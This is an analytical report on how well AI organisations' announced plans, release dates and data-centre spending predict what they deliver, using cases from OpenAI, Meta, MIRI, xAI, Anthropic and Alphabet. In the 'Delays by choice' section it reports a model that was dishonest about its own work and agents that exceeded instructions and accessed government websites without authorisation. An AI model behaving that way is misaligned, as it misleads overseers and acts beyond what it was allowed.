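Sutskever's shorter-term predictions were mixed. He expected to solve one-on-one Dota in a month, but it took two. He expected the robot hand to manage a Rubik's Cube or one of two similar feats within six months, using a particular learning algorithm. OpenAI announced the cube after 28 months, a slip ratio of 4.7, using a different algorithm. He also wrote that OpenAI would completely solve adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model) by the end of August 2017, but researchers were still fooling models that way years later.

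### Meta's change on open models

Meta kept its research aim but changed what it did with the results. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in January 2024 that the company wanted to build general intelligence and make it widely available. That July, in his essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he argued for releasing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. His reasons were that outside developers would improve Meta's models, that Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed technology, and that it could afford to give models away because it didn't make its money by selling access to them. He also expected Meta's Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry from 2025, but they did not.

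Even then, the policy was conditional. Zuckerberg had said in an April 2024 podcast interview that Meta would stop releasing models if their capabilities changed qualitatively and releasing them no longer seemed responsible. He gave this condition more prominence in July 2025, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* letter. He still wanted to share the benefits as broadly as possible, but wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that the company might be preparing to pull back from open source.

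For a while Meta kept to its plan of releasing open models. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, its first model after what Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) called a ground-up overhaul of its AI work. The model was available in Meta's own apps and, for selected partners, through a private preview. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made it even more closed than the models Meta's rivals sold. Meta said only that it hoped to open-source future versions.

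Meta followed through on that hope, though a forecaster would have had good reason to doubt that it would. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) describes the model's licence as "permissive". On 15 October Meta published the weights of a far larger model, with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a licence with "limited commercial terms", under which many developers can use the model free.

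However, Meta has not gone back to releasing everything. In September, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company would not say whether it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.3. Meta is also keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary for reasons of security and performance, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). At the end of 2026, Meta gives away a small model on easy terms and a large one on tighter terms, but does not release its best model.

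The reasons in Zuckerberg's 2024 essay were a better guide to Meta's later split between open and closed models than the essay's conclusion was. By 2026 Meta was offering developers its models through its own interface, which probably weakened the argument that it had no access to sell, at least for its strongest model. The value of attracting outside developers had, if anything, grown. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) describes Chinese companies as leading in open-weight models while businesses were growing wary of their AI bills. That left an opening for an American alternative. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model "by quite some margin", though still behind the best Chinese ones. A reader who had asked in 2024 when each of Zuckerberg's reasons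 might stop applying could have foreseen the split, though probably not its timing.

### MIRI's yearly plans

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley that tries to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI, reviewed its research plans in public for years, which few companies do. Its first technical agenda, from December 2014, listed mathematical problems about how an ideal reasoner should behave. One was how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that the reasoner has not yet proved or refuted. In September 2016 MIRI's researchers published a substantial answer, called logical induction, so the plan was a good guide to the next two years of work on that topic.

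MIRI's next plan fared worse. In 2016 it added a second agenda, closer to the machine learning of the time. Within about a year, two of the main researchers on it, Jessica Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, had left, and MIRI largely stopped the work. During 2017 it began a different line of research, which Nate Soares, then its executive director, described in a public post in November 2018. He also announced there that MIRI would keep most of its results private by default. He worried that some of them could speed up the development of dangerous AI, and he wanted researchers to be able to think without first asking whether each idea was safe to publish.

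After that, outsiders had to rely on MIRI's own account of its progress. In December 2020 MIRI reported that the research begun in 2017 had largely failed, meaning that neither Soares nor the cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as the main effort. This report is more credible than a favourable one would have been, because it gave donors a reason to leave. In January 2024 MIRI put policy work and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

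MIRI kept the same aim throughout, but most of its approaches to it lasted between one and three years. It reported each change frankly and reasonably soon in its posts, though readers could not have predicted the next change from any one post.

### Two ten-year government programmes

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982. It set up an institute under Kazuhiro Fuchi, gave it a ten-year plan in three stages, and spent over 50 billion yen, or about $400 million. The project was based on logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives conclusions from them. The institute was to build parallel computers designed to run logic programs at 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences a second. The original plan also included machine translation with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy.

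By 1992 the institute had built several prototype machines, the largest with hundreds of processors, and had written an operating system and a programming language for them. The machines' speed was roughly at the lower end of the target range. The institute had reduced or dropped its goals for translation, speech and vision. Meanwhile, ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap that few customers wanted specialised ones, and the ministry offered the software free to anyone. Someone who read the plan in 1982 would have known in outline what the institute would be building in 1990, but would have greatly overestimated its importance.

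The US military's research agency, DARPA, began its Strategic Computing programme in 1983, partly in response to Japan, and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. The programme tied AI research to three military applications, which were a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. According to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history, *Strategic Computing* (2002), Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to build up the underlying technology, while the agency's director, Robert Cooper, wanted demonstrations that would persuade Congress to fund the programme. Some of the dated milestones were therefore meant to win funding as well as to guide the research.

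DARPA's self-driving vehicle passed its first road test in May 1985, when it drove about a kilometre at walking pace, and by 1987 it could reach 20 km/h on a road. Driving across open country proved much harder, and DARPA wound the project down at the end of the decade. The pilot's assistant never got beyond simulators. Speech recognition and parallel computers made better progress. In 1987 Jacob Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office and cut AI funding sharply, and by the early 1990s the agency had shifted its focus to high-performance computing. DARPA still wanted a self-driving vehicle after the programme ended, and in 2005 a car from Stanford University won a DARPA race by driving itself across 212 km of desert.

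### What makes direction easier to predict

An organisation's plan is most reliable for predicting its work over the next year or two. OpenAI's Dota system and MIRI's logical induction both came from research already under way when the organisations described it. Three or more years ahead, a plan is a poor guide to which methods the organisation will use, and not a much better one to which projects it will pursue.

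The Fifth Generation project is the exception, probably because it depended so heavily on one method. Its machines, language and operating system were all designed for logic programming, so changing course would have meant starting again. OpenAI could move its staff and processors from games to text much more easily. A forecaster can therefore look at how much of what an organisation has bought and built would be useless for other work. Specialised equipment makes the direction easier to predict, but it also raises the risk of an expensive failure if the method is wrong.

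The Japanese project also had a single director and fairly secure funding, and we can't tell from one case which of these kept it on course. Strategic Computing had neither, and it changed direction soon after its managers were replaced. MIRI's machine-learning agenda faded when the people behind it left. But keeping the same leaders doesn't guarantee that a plan will hold. Altman and Greg Brockman, who signed OpenAI's 2016 goals, were still leading the company when it closed its first robotics team and when it disbanded the second. A new research head is therefore a good reason to forecast a wider range of outcomes, but keeping the same one is only a weak reason to be more confident.

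Competition is harder to use for prediction because it comes from outside the organisation. Japan's project helped DARPA get its money, and Chinese models gave Meta a reason to publish weights again. Nobody could have predicted either change from the organisation's own plan. Funding pressure is easier to anticipate, and it usually threatens side projects before the main research. Shao reports that Altman told staff in 2025 to give up "side quests", about a year before the robotics team lost its independence.

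Judging by these cases, OpenAI will probably still be working on general-purpose robots in 2028, since it has returned to them repeatedly. It is much less certain that its humanoid project will still be organised as it is today and control its robots in the same way.

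## How release dates slip

An organisation can carry out the project it announced but finish much later than it said it would. Psychologists were studying such delays long before AI laboratories began announcing models, and forecasters can start from their results when a laboratory has only a short record of its own.

### The planning fallacy

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for people's belief that their own project will go to plan, even though they know that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested it on 37 psychology students finishing their honours theses at the University of Waterloo. An interviewer telephoned the students and asked when they would submit, and also when they would submit if everything went as well or as poorly as it possibly could. The course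 coordinator then recorded when each thesis came in.

On average, the students expected to take 33.9 days and took 55.5, which is 1.64 times as long. Only 30% submitted by their best-estimate date, and even the worst-case dates were too early for about half of them. These averages slightly understate how late the students were, because they leave out four who still hadn't submitted two semesters later.

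In a second study, of 104 students and their everyday tasks, the students were on average 74% sure of finishing their academic projects on time, and they finished 37% of them on time. Telling some of the students that the purpose was to check how accurate their predictions were made no difference, so the overconfidence probably didn't come from wanting to impress the interviewer.

A third study suggests why. Students thought aloud while they predicted when they would finish an assignment, and 71% of their thoughts were about how the work would go, 7% were about past projects, and 3% were about what might go wrong. When they recalled an earlier delay, they tended to blame an outside event that wouldn't happen again. In a fourth study, the optimism disappeared among students told to connect their past experience with the new prediction.

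Students writing essays alone differ greatly from a company with thousands of staff, but experience and teamwork don't seem to prevent underestimates. Buehler and colleagues cite earlier research in which professional engineers consistently underestimated how long power station overhauls would take.

The thesis students' predictions were too early, but they correlated strongly with the actual dates (0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation), so students who predicted later dates generally finished later. A biased date can therefore still be informative once someone corrects for the bias. In the second study, 81% of the students whose academic project had an external deadline met it, but only 39% of them met their own prediction. A date that a customer or regulator will enforce therefore probably deserves more trust than one that a laboratory has set for itself.

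### Correcting a schedule by the record

Reference class forecasting is a way to make that correction. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, published by the Project Management Institute, traces it to Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo. The forecaster collects a sample of similar finished projects, works out the spread of their results, and then estimates where the new project is likely to fall within that spread. The forecaster considers the details of the new plan last because those details misled the planners.

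Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, simplified the method by comparing predicted with actual costs across a large sample of projects and turning the difference into a standard percentage to add to new estimates. According to guidance he helped write for the British government in 2004, adding 40% to a rail project's estimated budget gave it an even chance of staying within the new total, and adding 57% gave it an 80% chance. The same approach works for schedules, using slip ratios instead of cost overruns.

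Choosing which past projects to use as the sample is the hard part. A forecaster could compare the next Claude model with earlier Claude models, all frontier models or large software projects in general. Earlier Claude models are the most similar, but there are few of them and Anthropic's methods keep changing. There are thousands of software projects, but most have little in common with training a neural network.

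Forecasters can also overcorrect for delays. In the fifth study by Buehler and colleagues, observers who predicted when other people would finish made more use of past experience, but expected the work to take longer than it did. *Planning Fallacy*, an essay on the rationalist forum LessWrong, advises asking how long similar projects took "without considering any of the special properties of this project", and says the very long answer this produces will be true. That is good advice for most projects, but an outsider who assumes that every laboratory is always late would predict too late a date for a model that is already finished and only awaiting launch.

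### Announcing early on purpose

The planning fallacy is an honest mistake, but a company may also announce a product early, or give a date it doesn't believe, because the announcement itself is useful. Customers who expect a better product next spring may put off buying a competitor's, and a potential competitor may decide not to enter the market. The software industry uses the word "vaporware" for products that companies announce long before they can deliver them.

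Companies were accused of announcing vaporware before the word existed. In 1964 IBM announced a very fast computer in response to a machine from Control Data, a much smaller competitor, but did not deliver it until 1967. Control Data sued, alleging that IBM had announced nonexistent machines to stop customers from buying available ones, and the two companies settled in 1973.

In *Truth or Consequences* (2001), Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao examined whether companies deliberately announce release dates they won't meet. They modelled a company that announces a product while a rival decides whether to enter the market, then tested the model on personal-computer software, measuring vaporware by the gap between the announced and actual release dates. Their results suggested that some companies used vaporware on purpose to keep rivals out. This pattern across many products can't show whether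 any particular late product was a bluff, because a company that meant to deceive and one that was merely optimistic will both announce a date and miss it.

Deterring entry is probably a weaker motive for frontier AI developers, because their main rivals have already spent the money. They have a stronger motive to keep customers and investors from leaving. OpenAI published its February 2025 roadmap a few weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that shook technology stocks. Nolan reports that Altman had promised to "pull up some releases" in response to DeepSeek.

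### OpenAI's GPT-5 roadmap

In the roadmap he posted on 12 February 2025, Altman said that GPT-5 would incorporate o3, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model, and that the company would no longer release o3 separately. MacRumors interpreted his estimate of "weeks / months" as weeks for GPT-4.5 and months for GPT-5 in *OpenAI Reveals GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 Roadmap, Promises Simplified AI Experience*.

The plan for o3 lasted 51 days, until Altman announced a "change of plans" on 4 April in a post that Willison (2025) reproduces. He said OpenAI would release o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, "after all, probably in a couple of weeks", and GPT-5 "in a few months". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans GPT-5 release in "a few months"*, he gave three reasons: combining everything in one system had proved harder than expected, OpenAI had found it could make GPT-5 much better than it originally thought,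 and it wanted enough computing capacity to meet demand.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February, o3 and o4-mini on 16 April, and GPT-5 on 7 August. Altman never gave a number of weeks or months, so the slip ratios depend on how one reads his words.

| Promise | Time allowed, on a plausible reading | Time taken | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 in "weeks" (12 February) | 2 to 4 weeks | 15 days | 0.5 to 1.1 |
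| o3 and o4-mini in "a couple of weeks" (4 April) | 2 weeks | 12 days | 0.9 |
| GPT-5 in "months" (12 February) | 2 to 4 months | 176 days | 1.5 to 3.0 |
| GPT-5 in "a few months" (4 April) | 3 to 4 months | 125 days | 1.0 to 1.4 |

Both promises made weeks ahead were kept. On most readings, GPT-5 arrived much later than Altman first promised, although nearly six months still counts as "months", so he did not strictly miss a deadline. His second promise for GPT-5, in April, looks much more accurate, largely because he made it seven weeks later, when he knew about the integration problems. Scoring only the April promise would suggest that OpenAI was roughly on time.

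The same thing had probably happened once already. In December 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that a project codenamed Orion, which people expected to become GPT-5, was behind schedule and very expensive. According to the roadmap, Orion would instead be GPT-4.5. Nolan reports that the AI researcher Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, thought Altman was presenting "a major retreat" as good news. Measuring the delay from February 2025 leaves out that earlier delay.

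The roadmap was about as inaccurate in describing the products as in predicting their timing. Altman had said GPT-4.5 would be the last OpenAI model that didn't reason step by step, but on 14 April the company released another, GPT-4.1, for developers. GPT-5 did adjust how long it reasoned, as he had promised. However, free users got a limited number of messages, although he had promised them unlimited use at a standard setting. After complaints, OpenAI quickly let paying users choose an older model again.

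The short-range promises were reliable mainly because little work was left. OpenAI had first shown o3 in December 2024, so in April it was improving an existing model and preparing it for release. GPT-5 still needed research, and nobody could have known how long that would take.

### Elon Musk's deadlines

Elon Musk is the person in technology best known for missing deadlines. The Information noted in December 2025 that his companies had a long record of missing the aggressive deadlines he set in public, and that the year's misses would include promises about robots, robotaxis and AI models. The table lists nine of his better-known dated promises for Tesla's self-driving cars and for Grok, the family of models made by his AI company, xAI.

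| Promise | Made | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | October 2016 | End of 2017 | Missed |
| More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | April 2019 | 2020 | Missed |
| Grok 2 | July 2024 | August 2024 | Met |
| Grok 3 | July 2024 | End of 2024 | Missed by seven weeks |
| Paid, unsupervised Tesla rides in Austin | January 2025 | June 2025 | Partly met: rides began on 22 June with a Tesla employee in the car |
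| Grok 3.5 for subscribers | April 2025 | The following week | Missed: xAI went on to Grok 4 instead |
| Grok 4 | June 2025 | Just after 4 July 2025 | Met, on 9 July |
| Robotaxis available to half of the US population | July 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Grok 5 | August 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed: in November he moved it to early 2026 |

Musk met two of the nine promises, partly met one and missed six. The sample is skewed because people remember his most extravagant promises and forget the routine ones, so his true rate is probably higher. Comparing the promises by how far ahead he made them is more informative. He fully met none of the six made more than four months ahead and two of the three made closer to the date.

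The exception, Grok 3.5, shows that even a release promised within a week can slip. On 29 April 2025 Musk said subscribers would get an early version the next week. Grok 4 arrived ten weeks later. A promise of "next week" is reliable when the model has already passed its tests, but Grok 3.5 seems not to have passed them when Musk made his.

His misses also differ greatly in size. Grok 3 took 231 days against a plan of 183, a slip ratio of 1.26, which is lower than the thesis students' ratio. The million robotaxis were still far from being on the road at the end of 2025, when their ratio had already reached 3.9 and was still growing. Training a larger language model was by then a fairly familiar job, and xAI had the chips to do it. A million robotaxis would have needed a car that could drive itself safely almost anywhere, and nobody had yet built one. A forecaster should therefore keep separate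 records for xAI and Tesla, even though the same person announces their dates.

Musk also had less reason than most to be careful about dates. Tesla had been selling a package called Full Self-Driving since 2016, before the cars could do what its name suggested, and an early date made the package easier to sell. He may well have believed the dates too. His record looks much the same whether or not he did, so a forecaster can correct for it without knowing.

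### Delays by choice

In all these cases the work took longer than planned or turned out to be too hard. In autumn 2026 two laboratories delayed models they could have gone ahead with.

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without help. However, it was less honest than the previous Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to press ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). A week earlier, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that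 its agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, accessed government websites without authorisation.

OpenAI had tried and failed to train a well-behaved model, but difficulty alone does not explain this slip, because the company had a working product that customers wanted and could have released it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that the decision came the day before OpenAI's developer conference and that users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. He also notes that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, which counts against the suspicion that the announcement was meant to generate excitement. The safety explanation is more believable because the delay hurt OpenAI.

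Whether OpenAI delayed or cancelled the model depends partly on what counts as the same model. It never released GPT-6.1 Astra, but it said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, and by November Epoch was testing GPT-6.2 Astra. A forecast of "GPT-6.1 Astra by the end of October" therefore never came true, but a forecast of "a better Astra model" by then was wrong by only a few weeks.

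Anthropic's delay came at the start of a model's development. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment. He still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he adds that no safety or security incident prompted the decision, and calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

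Outsiders can't easily check this. Most of them seem to have learned of the November date only when Amodei said it had moved, so they can't work out a slip ratio or rule out that the run would have started late anyway. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving on to the later stages of training, as in any normal cycle. Another replied that if the company were using the announcement as cover, someone inside would probably expose it.

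Anthropic's other measures are some evidence that the delay is real. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to projects that include alignment. That would be a large sacrifice if the delay were only a pretence. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the company has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and will wait 14 days before using a new model in research meant to improve future ones.

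The two delays affect a capability forecast differently. GPT-6.1 Astra existed in September, and OpenAI's researchers knew what it could do, so the decision delayed public access without changing the company's own capabilities. Anthropic postponed the training itself, so the company will also get the new capability later. An outsider judging the state of AI by public releases would have underestimated OpenAI in October, but has no similar reason to think that Anthropic already has the model it postponed.

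Delays by choice are also harder to predict from a company's past schedule, because they depend on its standards and on what its tests find. They may cluster, since the same incidents and political pressure affect several developers at once. They often end when a condition is met instead of on a set date. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Anthropic named January, but Gangwar reports that it may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then, so January is best read as the earliest likely start. The work that must be finished first is subject to the planning fallacy, and Anthropic's security inventory, a smaller job, took more than four times as long as first planned.

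### Correcting an announced date

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a laboratory says it will release a new kind of model within 100 days, by 11 April. It has no record of its own, so a forecaster borrows six earlier promises about AI, all made at least a few months ahead. Their slip ratios, in order, are:

- 0.72 for Anthropic's automated red-teaming
- 0.93 for OpenAI's research intern
- 1.26 for Grok 3
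- 1.98 for GPT-5, reading "months" as three
- at least 3.9 for Tesla's million robotaxis
- 4.7 for OpenAI's robot hand and the Rubik's Cube

Multiplying 100 days by each ratio gives six possible release dates: 14 March, 4 April, 7 May and 18 July 2027, some time after 26 January 2028, and mid-April 2028. Two of the six fall on or before the announced date, so the laboratory has about a one in three chance of releasing on time. The median ratio is 1.62, which gives an even chance of release by about 12 June 2027. By 18 July the chance is about two in three.

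The middle ratio is close to the thesis students' 1.64, but with six hand-picked cases the match is mostly luck. The robotaxis and the robot hand needed research breakthroughs. If the laboratory is only training a larger version of a model it already sells, the forecaster should probably drop both cases, which brings the even-odds date forward to about 20 April. None of the six is a good comparison for a promise made two weeks ahead about a finished model, and OpenAI's record with o3 suggests leaving the date in such a promise unchanged.

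If 11 April passes without a release, the forecaster should re-estimate the date from the cases that are still possible, not simply add a few weeks. The two early cases are ruled out, and the lowest of the remaining four is 1.26. Only one of the four has the model released by 7 May, and the chance of a release by 18 July falls from two in three to one in two.

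## Spending and data-centre plans as evidence of future capability

Spending on data centres is better evidence of the scale of a laboratory's future models than its executives' statements are. A laboratory can announce a release date without spending anything, but someone has to pay for the land, chips and power to train a model long before it exists.

Companies commit to much of their spending early. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of technology companies' capital spending, reports that at the end of September 2026 Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of other obligations, mostly leases that hadn't yet begun. Many of the suppliers and landlords holding these contracts can demand payment even if Alphabet no longer wants to train the models it planned. Outsiders can also see the data centres being built.

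Spending on computing power is useful in a forecast because companies pay for the capacity before they can use it. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, held in February 2026, chief executive Sundar Pichai told analysts that how far the company could close the gap between demand and capacity that year was "a function of what we have done in the prior years".

### Capital-spending guidance and the outturn

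Capital spending pays for things a company will use for years, such as buildings, servers and network equipment. The table compares four companies' spending forecasts from the start of 2025 and 2026 with what they spent or now expect to spend. Where a company gave a range, the percentages use its midpoint.

| Company | Guidance for 2025 | Spent | Excess | Early guidance for 2026 | Guidance in October 2026 | Increase |
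|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | about $75bn | $91.4bn | 22% | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | 11% |
| Amazon | about $105bn | about $131bn | 25% | about $200bn | about $220bn | 10% |
| Meta | $60–65bn | $72.2bn | 16% | $115–135bn | $135–145bn | 12% |
| Microsoft | about $80bn (year to June) | about $88bn | 10% | $140bn or more (outside estimate) | about $170bn | up to 21% |

Alphabet's 2025 figure comes from its *2024 Q4 Earnings Call*. Meta's guidance and actual spending come from its annual results, Meta (2025) and Meta (2026). Amazon didn't name a total for 2025, but GeekWire reported that it planned to keep up its latest pace of $26.3 billion a quarter. Amazon's actual spending comes from Chain Store Age's *Amazon Q4 sales top Street; forecasts $200 billion in 2026 cap expenditures*. Microsoft's row is the weakest because its $80 billion was for AI data centres in a financial year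 that was already half over, while the $88 billion covers all its capital spending. The early figure for 2026 is Fitzgerald's own estimate, so part of that gap may be his error rather than Microsoft's.

The errors so far have all been underestimates. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent about 21% more in 2025 than they had first indicated, and they have since raised their 2026 guidance by about 11%. But the 2026 figures could still come down. To reach the bottom of its current range, Alphabet would have to spend at least $63 billion in the fourth quarter, 23% more than in its record third quarter. Meta would need to spend at least $49 billion, an increase of 41%. If both only matched their third-quarter spending, their totals for the year would fall within the ranges they gave at the start of the year.

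The companies may have been surprised by demand, but they also had a reason to give low first estimates. Amazon's shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading when it missed profit expectations and announced its $200 billion plan, GeekWire reported. A finance chief who wants to avoid that reaction can give a cautious figure in February and raise it later. Guidance becomes more accurate during the year. Amazon's later estimate for 2025 was $125 billion, only about 5% too low.

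Spending 20% more than planned doesn't necessarily buy 20% more computing power. Alphabet warned investors that supply, component prices and the timing of payments could all change its reported spending. In its latest revision, Microsoft cut $5 billion from its 2026 figure because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, so it will also have less computing power this year than planned.

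The totals also cover much more than frontier models. Alphabet's spending supports cloud customers, advertising and search as well as Google DeepMind. In January 2025 Meta expected most of its capital spending to go to its core business. Amazon's plan includes robotics and satellites. A forecaster can use guidance to predict a company's total spending quite well, but needs other evidence to estimate how much of it will go to the model developers.

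For 2027, the companies have so far offered only phrases such as "increase significantly" and "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald infers from these that the four will probably spend a combined trillion dollars. When they publish figures, it would be reasonable to add about 10% to them. Adding the full 21% by which spending exceeded plans in 2025 would be less safe, because the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, has fallen from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. They will have to borrow more to keep exceeding their plans.

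### Stargate and OpenAI's larger commitments

OpenAI's pledges cover several years and depend mostly on other companies' money. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. By September 2025 OpenAI was describing the goal as 10 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), published about 18 months after the announcement, describes a project whose ability to turn the idea into infrastructure was still unproven.

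Altman gave a higher total in the October 2025 livestream where OpenAI announced its research intern target. He put the company's commitments to all its suppliers at about $1.4 trillion, for more than 30 GW, and later said this was over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, so this wasn't necessarily a cut of more than half, but $1.4 trillion spread evenly over eight years would have come to about $875 billion by the end of 2030.

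Announced totals for spending and data-centre capacity combine arrangements that bind the parties to very different degrees. A signed contract obliges both sides to perform or pay. An option lets a company take more capacity without obliging it to, and a letter of intent records what the parties hope to agree. In September 2025 OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a letter of intent for at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems, with Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed them. Two months later Nvidia warned its shareholders that a final agreement might never follow. In February 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI instead.

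Oracle signed a contract reportedly worth $300 billion, but outsiders still couldn't rely on its delivery dates. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* reports that Oracle postponed several deliveries to OpenAI from 2027 to 2028. Oracle said at the time that no site it needed for the contract was late, but nobody could check this without seeing the contract's schedule. MEED also reports that the Stargate group halted its plans for sites in Norway and Britain and decided not to expand its main campus in Abilene, Texas. A forecaster should have counted those sites at well below their announced capacity, since the group could still abandon them.

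In August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The campus's stated capacity matches Stargate's entire original goal.

Stargate probably has between 1 and 2 GW running in late 2026, or 10% to 20% of its 10 GW goal, with nearly half of the four years gone. This estimate assumes that the Abilene campus, designed for eight buildings and about 1.2 GW, is now complete and that other sites have added a little. Oracle was already operating the first of the Abilene buildings in September 2025. A year later, builders were still working on the New Mexico campus, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. The estimate relies on design figures because the partners don't publish an up-to-date total that outsiders can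 check.

Stargate hasn't missed its target yet, because data centres take years to build and most of the capacity was always due late in the period. But the headline figure was a poor guide to what OpenAI would have by now. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company had about 1.9 GW across all suppliers at the end of 2025, compared with the 30 GW in Altman's total. Capacity for the next year is also uncertain. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reports that OpenAI discussed lowering its capacity expectations after candidates who favour restrictions on data centres won in the November elections.

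### Checking progress with permits and satellites

Plans for a large data centre are documented before it does any computing, because the developer needs building and environmental permits and either a grid connection or its own power plant. In November 2026, Texas permitted 620 gas engines with a total capacity of 2,582 megawatts (MW) at Stargate Frontier, another OpenAI campus. Thomas (2026), in the Cleanview newsletter, notes that an earlier permit, for 709 MW, covered less than half of what the campus needs. Readers of that earlier permit could therefore tell that the developer would need more power before the campus could run in full.

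A permit allows a company to build but doesn't require it to, so outsiders also need pictures of the site to see whether it is building. Thomas publishes one from 18 October that shows construction at Frontier well under way. A government can also stop issuing permits for political reasons. Texas had only just ended a two-month pause on permits, and its governor-elect had promised another during her campaign.

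Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public tracking of data-centre construction. Globaia's *The Build-out* explains that Epoch AI's researchers find candidate sites in company announcements, permits and the queues for grid connections, then use satellite images to confirm that construction has begun. Epoch AI dates the start of construction from the first visible land clearing or from local permits. It normally assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after it gets a roof, but assumes a later date if the cooling or power equipment isn't there yet.

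Epoch also uses cooling equipment to estimate a site's capacity, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be twice or half the estimate. But in practice, the estimates were almost exactly right in the two cases where Epoch knew the true figure, and within a factor of 1.5 where it had other evidence to compare them with.

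Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 its database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* shows that the database had grown to 96 sites by 18 November, with 76 operating and 20 under construction. More than half of the world's AI computing power may therefore still be at sites that Epoch doesn't track.

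GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites Epoch tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, and that many are designed to reach full capacity within two years. A company that breaks ground in January and promises to be running by December would have to build faster than any of these sites. That is possible, since xAI started up its first Colossus data centre in about four months, but xAI used an existing factory. A site that took 3.6 years on a two-year plan would have a slip ratio (actual time divided by planned time) of 1.8.

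Epoch measures build times from the start of construction, so its figures leave out delays before that point and projects that are announced but never begun. MEED cites a broader database in which 526 of the 583 projects that developers announced in 2025, or 90%, had yet to reach construction. Many of them may still go ahead, but an outsider who used only Epoch's build times would be too optimistic about a site where construction hasn't started.

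In February 2026, the data firm Sightline Climate found no sign of building work on up to 11 GW of the data-centre capacity due that year, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). TechSpot puts the total due at 16 GW or more, with only about 5 GW under construction. A typical build takes 12 to 18 months and only ten months of the year remained, so most of the unstarted capacity was almost certain to miss its date.

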